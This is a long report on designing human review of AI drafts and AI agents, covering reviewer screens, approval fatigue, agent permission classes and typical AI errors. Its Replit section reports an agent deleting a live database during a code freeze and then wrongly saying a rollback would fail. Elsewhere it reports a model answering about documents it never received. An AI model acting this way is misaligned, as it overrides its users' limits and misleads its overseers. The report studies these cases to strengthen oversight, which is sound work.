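| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
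|---|---|---|
| No help | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, with reasoning and a verdict | 86% | Significantly worse than with no help |

The full version helped most when the AI was right and hurt most when it was wrong. People relied on the information too much even though the screens carried several warnings that it could be misleading. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) found a similar imbalance with a different kind of help. Showing people a model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points when the model was right. When it was wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be due to chance.

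Explanations don't ensure that reviewers catch the AI's errors. *AI Consilium* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. In another study it summarises, explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis even though the explanations contained errors.

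Citations have the same weakness, as Chanda and colleagues found. When CORA was wrong and physicians thought none of its sources supported its answer, they kept their own correct answer in 23 of 25 cases. When they thought at least one source supported it, they kept their own answer in only 8 of 23. These numbers are small, and the physicians' ratings weren't randomly assigned, so difficult questions could have made physicians both more likely to see support and more likely to change their minds. Still, a link to a source can make a wrong answer seem more credible, so reviewers have to read the cited passage and check whether it justifies the claim.

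A caseworker who checks every sentence of the draft against the letter would catch an appointment date that the AI made up, but she would miss the mould, because no sentence in the draft mentions it. She also has to go through the problems in the letter and find where the draft deals with each one. If a draft contains six claims and each takes ten seconds to check, checking the claims adds a minute, or about 50p, to the review. Checking for missing problems adds little if she has already listed them.

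The best form of help may change as reviewers learn. When Jain and colleagues repeated part of their experiment after the raters had more practice, unassisted accuracy on the full set of sentences had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing raters the AI's full output with its verdict and confidence now made them less accurate than giving them no help. An office that tests a screen on new staff should test it again a few months later.

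### Making approval take some effort

Even when a system requires human approval, it can be easy to approve the work without checking it. Islam and colleagues built CoSLR, an AI system for systematic literature reviews, which gather and assess the existing research on a question. The system drafts research questions and search terms, summarises papers and writes a report. It stops three times and waits for the researcher to approve the search, choose the papers and validate the report. In principle, the researcher could get past each stop with a single confirmation.

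In autumn 2025, 63 people tried CoSLR for about 15 minutes each, then filled in a questionnaire. Most had a background in software engineering, and many were students. When asked how far they trusted the system's summaries and reports without additional human checking, 22 (35%) chose 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, and 19 chose 1 or 2. People who expected to save more time also tended to trust the output more. The answers show that many people were willing to accept output without checking it after only brief use, but the study did not record whether anyone did so at the checkpoints.

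Islam and colleagues recommend making checkpoints more demanding where an unnoticed error would do the most damage. There, a researcher might have to open a cited source or confirm particular claims before continuing. Elsewhere, a click would be enough. They advise against giving experienced users an easier check, because they found no reliable difference in trust between researchers and other participants. However, the study had only 63 participants, so it could easily have missed a difference.

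Requiring a reason for approval follows the same idea. It is better to ask for something the reviewer can only get from the source. For the tenant's letter, the form might ask her to mark the most serious problem the tenant reports. Someone who had read only the summary would mark the leaking window, and a colleague could see the mistake later. An open text box is unlikely to achieve much, because within a week it will be full of entries such as "fine" and "checked".

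Many forms demand a written reason only when someone rejects the output. Approving then takes a second and rejecting takes several minutes, which gives a tired caseworker an incentive to approve. If the association can't ask for a reason in both cases, it should at least make rejecting as quick as approving. Requiring a reason every time would add more than eight hours of work a day if it took thirty seconds on each of 1,000 daily drafts, and reviewers who find the question pointless will learn to answer it without thinking.

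### Using a second reader

A second reviewer catches some of the first one's errors if they miss different things. Jain and colleagues collected several ratings for each sentence and took the majority view, which raised human accuracy from 75.1% to 80.6% on the full set. On the difficult sentences, when people could also see the AI's quotations, it raised accuracy from 75.1% to 84.5%. But it took about five or six people per sentence, which few offices could afford.

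If two caseworkers each catch 70% of errors and their mistakes are unrelated, together they catch 91%. Real pairs will do worse, because some errors are hard for everyone. In the study of draft replies to patients, at least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each faulty draft, so two of them picked at random would both have missed a given faulty draft at least 41% of the time.

The second reader should work from the letter and the original draft, without seeing the first reader's verdict. Otherwise she may defer to her colleague, much as people defer to a machine. The first reader may also read less carefully because she knows someone else will look.

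In the complaints office, a second three-minute check of the 200 flagged drafts would cost £300 a day. At best it would catch five of the seven errors that the first reader missed and save £302, so a second reader for every flagged letter is barely worth the money. A second reader is probably worth it for the much smaller number of letters that report a danger to someone's health, where the average loss from an error is far more than £60.

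### Using another AI as a first check

A second AI system costs much less than a second person and doesn't get tired. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a randomised trial in which 72 physicians with training in AI assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into three of the recommendations. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on the average judgement of three language models from different families.

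The physicians with this extra information scored 7.6 points higher for diagnostic reasoning, although the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points. They received both pieces of information together, so the trial can't show which one helped. Showing the AI's confidence did not help in the Google DeepMind experiment, where the verdict and the confidence came from the same assistant, so a confident mistake looked trustworthy. In this trial, other models could contradict ChatGPT and prompt the physician to look again.

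The trial also favoured the AI checkers, because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's output by hand and the other models had no particular reason to make the same mistakes. In real use, two language models might both overlook a detail in the middle of a long letter, or both assume that a cough is irrelevant to a repair. If a scanner turned "mould" into "would", every model that worked from the scanned text would start with the same wrong word. The second system should therefore read the original letter, preferably as an image, and come from a different model family. Even with both precautions, the two systems may still make some of the same mistakes.

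A green light is the main danger. Suppose an AI checker in the complaints office flags 24 of the day's 40 faulty drafts, and caseworkers correct 90% of those. What happens to the other 16 decides whether the checker is useful:

| Caseworkers' catch rate on unflagged errors | Errors they catch in total |
|---|---|
| 70%, as before | 32.8 of 40 |
| 40% | 28 of 40 |
| 30% | 26.4 of 40 |

Without the checker, the caseworkers would have caught 28 errors. If the absence of a flag makes them relax so much that they catch fewer than 40% of the remaining errors, the office is worse off than before. One precaution is to show only warnings and never mark a case as correct. Another is to reveal the AI's warnings only after the caseworker has finished her own check, but then the warnings can't save her any time.

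### Whether a reviewer can make a better system worse

If the AI is better at a task than the person checking it, that person's corrections may do more harm than good. The largest evidence for this comes from Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), who combined 106 experiments on people working with AI. Margondai and colleagues give Vaccaro's main figures as effect sizes, where 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 medium. People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64, but worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23.

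The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed people alone by 0.46. When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. The results varied greatly, and most of the experiments predate today's language models.

Trials with language models have partly confirmed this. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested whether access to GPT-4 improved physicians' diagnostic reasoning. Margondai and colleagues report that physicians' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, not a significant difference. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. In two later trials that *AI Consilium* describes, doctors with AI did better than doctors without it, but not necessarily better than the AI alone.

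This result depends on the task, so it may not justify removing the caseworker. A diagnosis from a written case has a fixed answer, and the AI has all the information that the doctor has. A caseworker may know things the AI doesn't, such as that the tenant phoned yesterday or that the contractor has gone out of business. She also only has to compare a draft with a letter, which is often easier than writing the reply. In the complaints office, she would have to spoil about 3% of the 960 good drafts to cancel out the 28 errors she corrects each day. That is possible, and the association should measure how many she spoils, but a caseworker who changes only what the letter contradicts should spoil far fewer.

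People who are less accurate than the AI overall can also improve its results if they judge only the cases where they are more accurate. In the Google DeepMind experiment, the AI judged 87.7% of all the sentences correctly, while people, voting by majority, judged 80.6% correctly. On the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, people scored 71.3% and the AI 60.5%. When Jain and colleagues used human judgements for those sentences and the AI's for the rest, overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. Giving the people search results and quotations raised it to 91.3%.

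The design of the review can also determine whether it helps. In the same experiment, similar people using the same AI either became more accurate or gained nothing, depending on which parts of its output they saw. The objection is strongest where an organisation shows a reviewer the verdict of an AI that is better at the task than she is and asks whether she agrees. It will apply to more tasks as AI improves, so a review that helps this year may do harm after an update. The association would detect that harm only by periodically comparing unreviewed drafts with reviewed ones.

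### Two screens for the same reply

A caseworker could see the invented tenant's letter, which describes a leaking window and mentions mould on page two, on either of these screens. The AI, the letter and the draft are the same on both.

| Field | Poor screen | Better screen |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Please review this reply" | "Does the reply deal with every hazard, request and date in the letter?" |
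| Letter | A link to a file | Both scanned pages, open on the left |
| Summary | Four lines in bold at the top | None |
| Reviewer's own list | None | She highlights each problem in the letter before the draft appears |
| Draft | A finished letter | The same letter, in which she links each highlighted problem to the sentence that answers it |
| Facts and promises | No markings | The software marks dates, amounts and promises for her to check against the letter or the repairs policy |
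| AI's confidence | "96% confident", in green | None |
| Second AI check | None | Possible omissions, which appear after she has made her links |
| Progress | A count of replies still to do today | The time planned for this letter, with a button to ask for more |
| Decision | A large "Send" button and a small "Reject" link that opens a long form | "Send", "Correct" and "Ask the duty manager", all the same size |
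| Record | Her name and the time she clicked | The passages she highlighted, her changes and who decided |

On the poor screen, the caseworker reads the summary and the draft, sees that they agree and presses "Send". The record shows that a person approved the reply. On the better screen, she highlights the window, the missed appointments, the mould, the boy's cough and the request for an apology. She can link three of these to sentences in the draft, but no sentence addresses the mould or the cough, so "Send" stays inactive. She presses "Ask the duty manager", who arranges an emergency inspection.

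The better screen can still fail. If the reviewer skims page two and doesn't highlight the mould, her list will look complete, and the reply will go out unless the second AI check alerts her. She could also link the mould to the sentence that offers an appointment in three weeks, since that is technically an answer. The office should therefore keep its rule that any letter containing certain words, such as "mould", goes to someone who knows the repair deadlines.

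The better screen also takes longer, at about five minutes a letter. The office's 16.7 hours of checking a day would be enough for the 200 flagged letters, but checking all 1,000 this way would take more than 83 hours. For the other letters that a person checks, the office could keep the open letter, the specific question and the equal buttons, which add the least time.

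## Reviewing AI agents that take actions

An AI agent that acts through tools may not wait for a person's approval, whereas a draft reply reaches the tenant only when the caseworker checking it presses Send. Suppose the invented housing association has an agent refund overpaid rent. A tenant writes that her bank paid her March rent of £412 twice. The agent reads her letter, finds her account and the second payment, checks for earlier refunds, updates the account, pays the money and emails her. The money has left the bank by the time anyone reads "Refund of £412 completed".

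### How errors build up over many steps

Suppose the refund takes 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent, the chance of a faultless run is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 50 refunds a day, about nine would contain at least one mistake. If the agent got each step right 95% of the time, about 36% of runs would be faultless.

The steps in a real task aren't independent. An agent sometimes corrects its own mistakes, and many mistakes are harmless. But an early mistake can ruin everything that follows. If the agent opens the account of another tenant with the same name at step three, it can carry out the remaining 17 steps correctly and still refund the wrong person.

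An agent's account of its work may not reveal its mistakes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, watched eight people supervise existing agents on tasks such as booking travel and filling in a spreadsheet. The agents' most common error was a mismatch between the action listed and the one carried out. In one case, the list recorded a click on July 4 as the start date, but the screenshot showed July 9. Newer agents may make this mistake less often, but a reviewer who reads only the list can't tell when it happens.

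### The Replit database deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out a programming agent made by Replit. Fortune (2025) reports that his project was under a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including records on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

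The agent then generated a message that a rollback, which restores an earlier version, would not work. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data. heise online's *Artificial intelligence* adds that a backup existed and that the app was only a demo, although it held real data. Lemkin still lost about 100 hours of work. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a message.

Most of the public account comes from Lemkin's posts. It includes the agent's explanations of its behaviour, such as having panicked. These are poor evidence of the cause, because the same system had just been wrong about the rollback. The set-up is more informative. According to heise online, Replit at the time used one database for previews, testing and the live app, so a command meant for test data could destroy real data. The freeze evidently did not block the command either.

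Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. In a post reproduced by NDTV, he said the company had begun automatically separating test databases from live ones. He also said users could restore from backups with one click, and he promised a planning mode for discussing changes without risking their code. According to SaaStr, the new default restricts the agent to the test database. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent can read live data through a copy but can't change it.

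The agent's changes to the test database can still reach the live one. When a user publishes an app, Replit applies the structural changes from the test database to the live database, including deleted columns and tables. A user who let the agent tidy up the test database could therefore lose live data by publishing, so somebody should read the list of structural changes first.

### Sorting actions into classes

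The association can decide in advance which of the refund agent's actions need a person. It sorts them by what would happen if they were wrong and gives each class a rule:

| Class | The refund agent's actions | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reading | Opens the letter, the tenant's account and the refund policy | Allow, for this tenant's records only |
| Drafting | Writes the email and prepares the payment | Allow |
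| Reversible change | Marks the case "refund proposed" or adds a note to the account | Log, with the old value, so that staff can undo it |
| Irreversible or external action | Pays the money or sends the email | Ask first |
| Irreversible or external action that the job never needs | Deletes payment records or changes a tenant's bank details | Forbid |

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar scheme for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. The agent can read files freely, and it can edit files inside the project because developers can review and undo those edits. Most other actions go through a check, to prevent mistakes like those in Anthropic's incident log. In one incident, a user asked the agent to cancel "my job", and it tried to delete the job with the closest matching name, which could have belonged to somebody else. The refund agent could pick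 the wrong tenant in the same way.

An action's name is a poor guide to its class. Marking a case "refund proposed" is reversible if a person reads the list before paying, but not if the finance system pays every case with that label overnight. Deleting a table is routine in a test database but disastrous in a live one. The association therefore has to trace what each action sets off, much as it did with its letters.

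A delay can also move an action into a safer class. If the bank holds approved payments until four o'clock, staff can cancel a mistaken one until then. An outbox can hold emails for the same period.

The association should enforce these rules in software that the agent can't alter. The agent may fail to follow an instruction such as "never pay without approval", because the model processes it as text along with everything else. It is safer to give the agent a bank login that can prepare payments but not release them, so that a mistaken attempt to pay only produces an error message.

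The "ask first" class may be small. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed 998,481 actions by its customers' agents and classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as emailing a customer. Anthropic's model Claude classified the actions from limited context, and nearly half of them came from software engineering. The share is higher in the refund example, where two of the 20 steps, the payment and the email, are irreversible.

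### Approval fatigue

If a person had to approve all 20 steps of each refund, 50 refunds a day would mean 1,000 prompts. At nine seconds each, a caseworker would need two and a half hours. In the same time, she could spend three minutes reviewing each refund as a whole, with the letter and the payment record open.

Many short prompts also wear down attention, which Anthropic calls *approval fatigue*. *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, by Gomes and McPeak, describes the same problem at Cursor, which makes programming software: people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts.

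In an earlier count by Anthropic, Claude Code users accepted 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the rate at 97%. Most of the commands were probably safe, so these rates alone don't show that users were careless.

Anthropic also tested whether people would stop a dangerous command. It used 1,053 paid testers, who knew that the company was evaluating them but not what it was measuring. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts.

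Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a separate AI check decides whether each action may go ahead. The check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The testers blocked only six that the check had let through, so a person and the check together would have stopped 943.

The company published these figures about its own product as it made auto mode the default. The testers had no project of their own at risk, so they may have been less careful than a developer at work. The company also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users had chosen their own mode, and people who choose manual approval may do different work. The experiment is better evidence than this comparison, and the decline within a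 session is hard to explain without fatigue.

People also change how they supervise as they gain experience. In Anthropic's February data, users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. It acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. The data don't show whether people interrupted at the right moments.

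On this basis, Anthropic argues that regulators should not require a person to approve every action, because this adds friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic sells agents, so it benefits from fewer interruptions, but its experiment does support letting routine actions proceed without approval. It doesn't support letting an agent pay refunds without asking. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live infrastructure themselves. Software developers can also test an agent's work by running it, but a landlord can't test whether a payment will go to the right tenant before making it.

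### Approving a plan

Alternatively, the agent can write a plan and wait for a person to approve it. Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A plan shows the whole proposal, so the reviewer can object to its purpose as well as its details. Some rejections may only reflect different tastes in programming, so the gap doesn't measure how many errors people caught.

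For the tenant's refund, the plan might read "Return the second March payment of £412 to the account it came from." A caseworker could notice that the tenant had asked for the money to go towards April's rent instead, though she couldn't foresee the agent opening the wrong tenant's account. Reviewing a plan catches misunderstandings before the agent acts on them, but the payment still needs its own check.

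People who delegate long tasks want something similar. For *Compass vs Railway Tracks*, Petridis, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 16 professionals to write instructions for a long project, once for a colleague and once for an AI system. The instructions for AI were far more rigid, because participants doubted that it would work out what they meant or stop when it should. Based on their responses, the paper proposes that AI systems produce a rough draft to settle what the result should be, then do a test run to reveal problems. Nobody ran the instructions, so the study can't show whether what participants wanted would have helped.

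The association could apply both ideas before the agent handles any money by having the agent process 100 old refund requests without paying anything. It could then compare the agent's proposed payments with what staff paid. This would reveal a recurring mistake, such as ignoring earlier refunds, at less cost than finding it through live payments.

### Checking in at milestones

A check partway through can stop an early mistake from spreading. Zhou and colleagues found that seven of their eight participants disliked checking only at the end. When a result was wrong, participants usually read the agent's steps from the beginning until they found the first error. They then corrected it and waited for the agent to redo the rest.

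Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a method for choosing when to interrupt. For each possible checkpoint, the method adds the time the check takes to the expected time for finding and redoing mistakes. It then picks the set of checkpoints with the lowest expected total. As a result, it schedules checks earlier when steps are unreliable and uses fewer of them when they are slow.

In one study, 48 people supervised a simulated agent on shopping, image editing and a cooking game. Each person worked both with and without intermediate checks. The checks cut completion time by 13.54% on average, and 39 of the 48 preferred having them.

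The method minimises time and assumes that the user recognises an error at a checkpoint. That is reasonable for image editing, where the agent can simply redo a mistaken edit. A refund to the wrong tenant may be lost for good, so the association should check before the payment, even if this slows the work. Among the reversible steps, the best checkpoint is probably right after the agent matches the letter to a tenant and a payment, because everything afterwards depends on that match.

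An agent can also stop to ask the user when something is unclear. In Anthropic's data, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. The most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 13% were to clarify vague or incomplete requests. Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

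The refund agent will not stop for an ambiguity it fails to detect. Ordinary software can stop it in some cases whether or not it detects a problem, for example when two tenants share a name, the tenant has already had a refund this year, or the amount is over £500.

### Reviewing the finished work

Checking an agent's actions afterwards is too late to stop a payment, but it can reveal a fault before the agent repeats it. In *From Review to Reuse*, a preprint from September 2026, Wu, Wang and colleagues studied how people do this kind of checking. They built a tool that turns an agent's completed run into a diagram of its steps, with lines showing which step used which data. Users can open a step to see its inputs and outputs.

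Twenty regular users of AI agents, aged 18 to 32, each reviewed two or three completed tasks, such as screening CVs and sorting customer reviews. Each person worked at least once with the diagram and once without it, and the researchers varied the order. They replayed recorded runs so that everyone given the same task saw the same mistake. Participants then judged whether the agent had succeeded.

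They judged correctly in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram and 7 of 23 without it. The researchers also used screen recordings to classify how people had checked:

| What participants did | Correct judgements |
|---|---|
| No checking observed | 0 of 3 |
| Looked only at the output | 1 of 10 |
| Looked only at the diagram | 0 of 2 |
| Looked at both without comparing them | 4 of 8 |
| Compared information from different sources | 17 of 23 |

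Comparing sources included checking the output against the original request. People who looked only at the output often checked that the expected files or rows existed, but not whether their contents were right. One participant saw three CVs and three rows in a spreadsheet, assumed that the agent had succeeded, and compared this to trusting the summary on a bank statement.

The large difference between 1 of 10 and 17 of 23 proves little about the effect of comparing sources. Participants chose how to check, so the careful ones may have both compared sources and noticed more. The samples are also small. Even if every session were independent, 1 of 10 would fit a true success rate from under 1% to about 45%, and 17 of 23 would fit one from about 52% to 90%. The sessions came from only 20 people, which makes the uncertainty larger. Every run contained an error, so a participant who distrusted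 everything would have scored perfectly, and the study can't show how often cross-checking leads people to reject good work.

The comparison with and without the diagram is somewhat stronger evidence, because the researchers decided who saw the diagram and when. The diagram's benefit depended on the error. When the agent sent two groups of articles to the wrong places, five of six people noticed with the diagram and one of six without it. When the agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European, three of six noticed with the diagram and two of six without it. A diagram can show that a step is missing or connected wrongly, but not that the agent misread a word.

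One of the study's errors could easily occur in refunds. The agent read a list of existing customer reviews but didn't use it to filter out old reviews before saving new ones. Only two of the six people who had the diagram noticed, and nobody without it did. A refund agent could open the list of earlier refunds, ignore it and pay the same tenant twice. The log would correctly show that the agent had opened the list, so a reviewer would have to compare the new payment with the list herself to catch the duplicate.

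### A review plan for the refund agent

Each form of review would catch different mistakes in the tenant's refund:

| Form of review | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | A wrong payment, if the reviewer is still reading | Almost anything, once she clicks by habit |
| Approval of the plan | A misunderstanding of what the tenant wants | Mistakes made while carrying out the plan |
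| Check-in at a milestone or on ambiguity | A wrong match before later steps depend on it | Later mistakes and ambiguities that nothing flags |
| Review of the finished work | Duplicate payments and recurring faults | The chance to stop the payment |

For routine refunds, the association could approve one standard plan instead of 50 individual ones a day. The agent would then read, draft and make logged changes without interruption. If one of the fixed rules applied, such as the rule for two tenants with the same name, software would stop the agent and a caseworker would decide how to proceed.

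The agent would prepare the payment and the email together, then wait for the caseworker to review them. She would see both beside the tenant's letter, the two March payments and the list of earlier refunds. This evidence should come straight from the association's records, not from the agent's summary. She would make 50 decisions a day instead of 1,000, and each would be worth her time under the same cost rule as any other check. She would still need the same time, knowledge and authority as a reviewer of drafts.

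Unusual requests, such as a refund covering three years of service charges, should get a separate plan that a caseworker approves before the agent changes anything.

At the end of each day, someone in finance could compare the bank's list of payments with the list of refunds that caseworkers approved. This takes a few minutes and doesn't depend on the agent's account of its work. If the bank shows 51 payments and the caseworkers approved 50, finance should suspend the agent's access until somebody can explain the extra one.

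## Typical flaws in AI output and the cost of missing them

AI tends to make different errors on different tasks, so the task is a good guide to what a reviewer should check first. A caseworker in the hypothetical complaints office may not know which model produced the text on her screen, but she knows whether she asked for a summary, a calculation or a draft letter.

| Task | Typical flaw | How it looks to a reviewer | Cheapest reliable check |
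|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | A missing fact, or a claim stronger than the original | Short, clear and apparently complete | List the problems in the original and look for each one, then trace the strongest claim back to its source |
| Extraction or transcription | A wrong or made-up value | A normal date, name or amount in the right box | Compare the value with its place on the scan |
| Research | A source that doesn't exist or doesn't support the claim | A neatly formatted reference | Find the source and read the cited passage |
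| Calculation | A wrong total | A precise figure | Redo the sum in a spreadsheet |
| Classification | More errors for some groups than for others | A plausible label on each letter | Count the errors in a sample separately for each group |
| Drafting | A promise the organisation can't keep | Helpful customer service | Look up every date, amount and commitment |

### Summaries

The reply that didn't address the mould was based on a summary that left it out. A summary can also overstate what someone wrote. Suppose a tenant writes that she may have missed one call from the contractor, and the summary reads "Tenant missed contractor's calls". The next caseworker could refuse her compensation because of something she never said.

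A summariser has to drop most of the text, often without information about the decision the reader will use the summary to make. It can easily lose words such as "may" and "one" because the sentence still reads well without them. A caseworker short of time should first check the claim that would hurt a tenant most if it were wrong.

Published error rates for summaries are difficult to apply to the office because they depend on the model, the length of the documents and what the researchers counted as an omission. A simple count of missing facts would give the mould and the request for an apology equal weight.

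### Extraction and transcription

Suppose a tenant writes that her heating failed on 3 November, and the AI records 8 November. The landlord may then appear to have met a repair deadline it missed. Poor handwriting or a bad scan can cause this kind of error. A form that requires a date makes the error more likely, because the software cannot record that the date is illegible.

Sometimes the AI never receives the document. Hetzscholdt (2026), in *AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received*, warns that file uploads can fail silently and that developers train models to give answers that look complete. He reports that when OpenAI deleted images and then asked its o3 model about them, the model still answered in 86.7% of cases. OpenAI has replaced o3 several times since, so this is not a current rate.

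The test also doesn't measure how often files go missing in practice. If 1% of the office's 1,000 daily letters failed to load and its system behaved like o3, about nine tenants a day would have a summary of a letter the system never read. Hetzscholdt recommends that systems report what they read and that answers quote the source. The office can also let every field accept "not found" and have ordinary software reject impossible values, such as a date in the future. That would not catch a plausible date such as 8 November, so a person should compare any date that affects a deadline with the scan.

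### Research

Brodie Runciman, a lecturer in teacher education at the University of Edinburgh, found about 20 apparently made-up references in papers for a reform of Scotland's school curriculum. HeadTopics' *Education Scotland AI Fabricated Sources Curriculum Error* reports that Education Scotland, the agency responsible, updated the papers and said it had used AI to edit the text. Runciman suspects that AI also wrote some of the content. The article needs checking too, because it calls a reference dated 2025 impossible on the grounds that the year has not arrived, but it was published in November 2026.

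A language model asked for a reference generates text that resembles one. It can combine a likely author, a likely title and a real journal into a citation for an article that doesn't exist. Many research tools search a collection of real documents and write an answer from the results. This method, called *retrieval-augmented generation*, reduces the risk but doesn't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17–33% in legal research tools of this kind. The tests date from 2024, so these rates are for an earlier generation of tools.

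Searching for a cited title takes about a minute and usually exposes a source that doesn't exist. The search won't catch a real source that doesn't support the claim, so the reviewer also has to read the cited page.

### Calculation

A model may generate a total the way it generates words, by choosing likely digits, unless the software around it passes the sum to a calculator. A draft in the complaints office might offer £105 for three missed appointments at £25 each plus a £40 heating allowance, when the correct total is £115. The caseworker may check that both amounts match the policy but not check the addition.

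Having ordinary software do the sums is safest. A test score for the model alone would not show how often the office's totals are wrong, because programs that use the same model may or may not include a calculator.

A reviewer can sometimes spot a wrong figure without recalculating it, by comparing it with a single reliable number that it can't exceed. One of the Scottish papers claimed that more than 200,000 pupils had studied physical education at Higher level. Fewer than 150,000 pupils in total had sat exams that summer, across all subjects, at Higher and the levels directly above and below it.

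### Classification

Urgency labels can be right most of the time and still fail one group of tenants badly. Suppose the model labels 95% of the office's 1,000 letters correctly. It could be right on 97% of the 900 typed letters in standard English but only 77% of the 100 letters from tenants who are still learning the language. The model may have learned from far fewer examples of the second kind of writing, or it may depend on words such as "mould" that some tenants don't use.

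A caseworker who sees one label at a time can't see the pattern, so she has to sort a sample by group and count the errors in each. With the rates above, 30 letters from the larger group would contain about one wrong label, and 30 from the smaller group about seven. Samples of this size are enough to detect a large gap, though not a small one. The association should collect no more personal data than it needs for this check, and it may be able to use features of the letters themselves, such as whether they are handwritten.

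A general rate cannot replace this count, because the flaw is a difference between groups in the office's own post. In the ICO's study of recruitment tools, many employers had not fully compared groups of candidates in this way.

### Drafting

A draft might end with "Our surveyor will visit you on Tuesday morning" when nobody has booked a surveyor. Letters that apologise for a problem usually offer a solution, so a model trained on such letters tends to offer one too. The model has no information about which appointments exist unless the software connects it to the repairs calendar.

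The sentence looks like good service, so a caseworker who wants to help the tenant may be glad to see it. She should check the date against the calendar before she sends it. Better still, the software could leave the date blank until somebody makes a booking. The error rate depends mostly on set-up choices like this and on what the association can offer, so another organisation's rate would be a poor guide.

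### Deloitte's reports for two Australian governments

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consulting firm Deloitte to review the system that penalises jobseekers who don't meet their obligations. The department agreed that Deloitte could use a ChatGPT-based tool to analyse the system's code. But the known errors came from two other uses of AI. Deloitte (2025) told the Department of Finance that, just before delivering its report, staff had used AI to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format the citations. A model told to complete a citation may fill the gaps with plausible text.

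Deloitte had trained its staff on the technology's limits and on comparing output with sources. It told the Department of Finance that staff had reviewed the output, correcting some errors and missing others. Six weeks later, chief executive Joanne Gorton wrote in Deloitte's *Apology* (2025) that appropriate review and oversight processes "were not followed". Both accounts could be true if staff looked at the output but didn't check it as thoroughly as the firm's rules required. They probably thought of the citations as a formatting job and checked details such as italics and page numbers.

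An academic raised the alarm after reading the published report, and a journalist sent the department a list of problems, which Rishniw forwarded to Deloitte in *Urgent response requested* (2025). The report cited two books by the legal scholar Lisa Burton Crawford, who confirmed that neither existed. She had written blog posts with similar titles, so the references would have looked plausible even to someone who knew her work. The report also cited a real article by Terry Carney, under the wrong title, to support a principle of software design. According to the journalist, the article argues against excessive conditions on welfare. Fortune (2025) adds that the report contained a made-up quotation from a federal court judgment.

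Tania Rishniw, a deputy secretary at the department, asked Deloitte to repay the last instalment of A$97,587.11. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) puts the report's price at A$439,000, so the instalment was about 22% of the total. Rishniw wrote that Deloitte had acknowledged breaking its own policy on telling clients about AI use, and she disputed its claim to have told the department what caused the errors. Deloitte agreed to a partial refund, and the Department of Finance began reviewing Deloitte's place on the list of approved suppliers. Gorton gave no details of any action against the staff involved.

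Crawford, who belonged to neither organisation, was credited with books she hadn't written. Jobseekers also had a stake in whether the review was sound. Deloitte maintains that its corrections didn't affect the findings or recommendations, and the correspondence contains no evidence that any jobseeker lost money because of the errors.

Deloitte's chief risk officer directed a review of the whole report, and the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations published the corrected version in October 2025. According to the notice on the *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025), the department had to replace that version with another corrected one in February 2026. Contract templates from the Department of Finance now let a government body refuse the use of AI. If the body allows it, the supplier may use only approved systems and must check their output and keep detailed records.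 The Department of Finance's notice about the templates doesn't mention Deloitte.

paNOW's *Newfoundland and Labrador overhauls procurement after report errors thought to be AI* (2026) describes false citations in two reports for the Canadian province, one of them by Deloitte Canada. Companies bidding for provincial work must now say whether they intend to use AI.

In October 2026, Western Australia's government found itself in much the same position. It had paid Deloitte A$166,000 for a study on merging three universities. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which relays reporting by The Guardian, says that Deloitte disclosed in the study that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. The study contained false references, and a link to a World Health Organization report still had ChatGPT metadata in its address. Two of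 its totals were also wrong:

| Merger option | Costs listed | Correct total | Total in the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtin and Western Australia, high cost | A$514m + A$145m | A$659m | A$399m |
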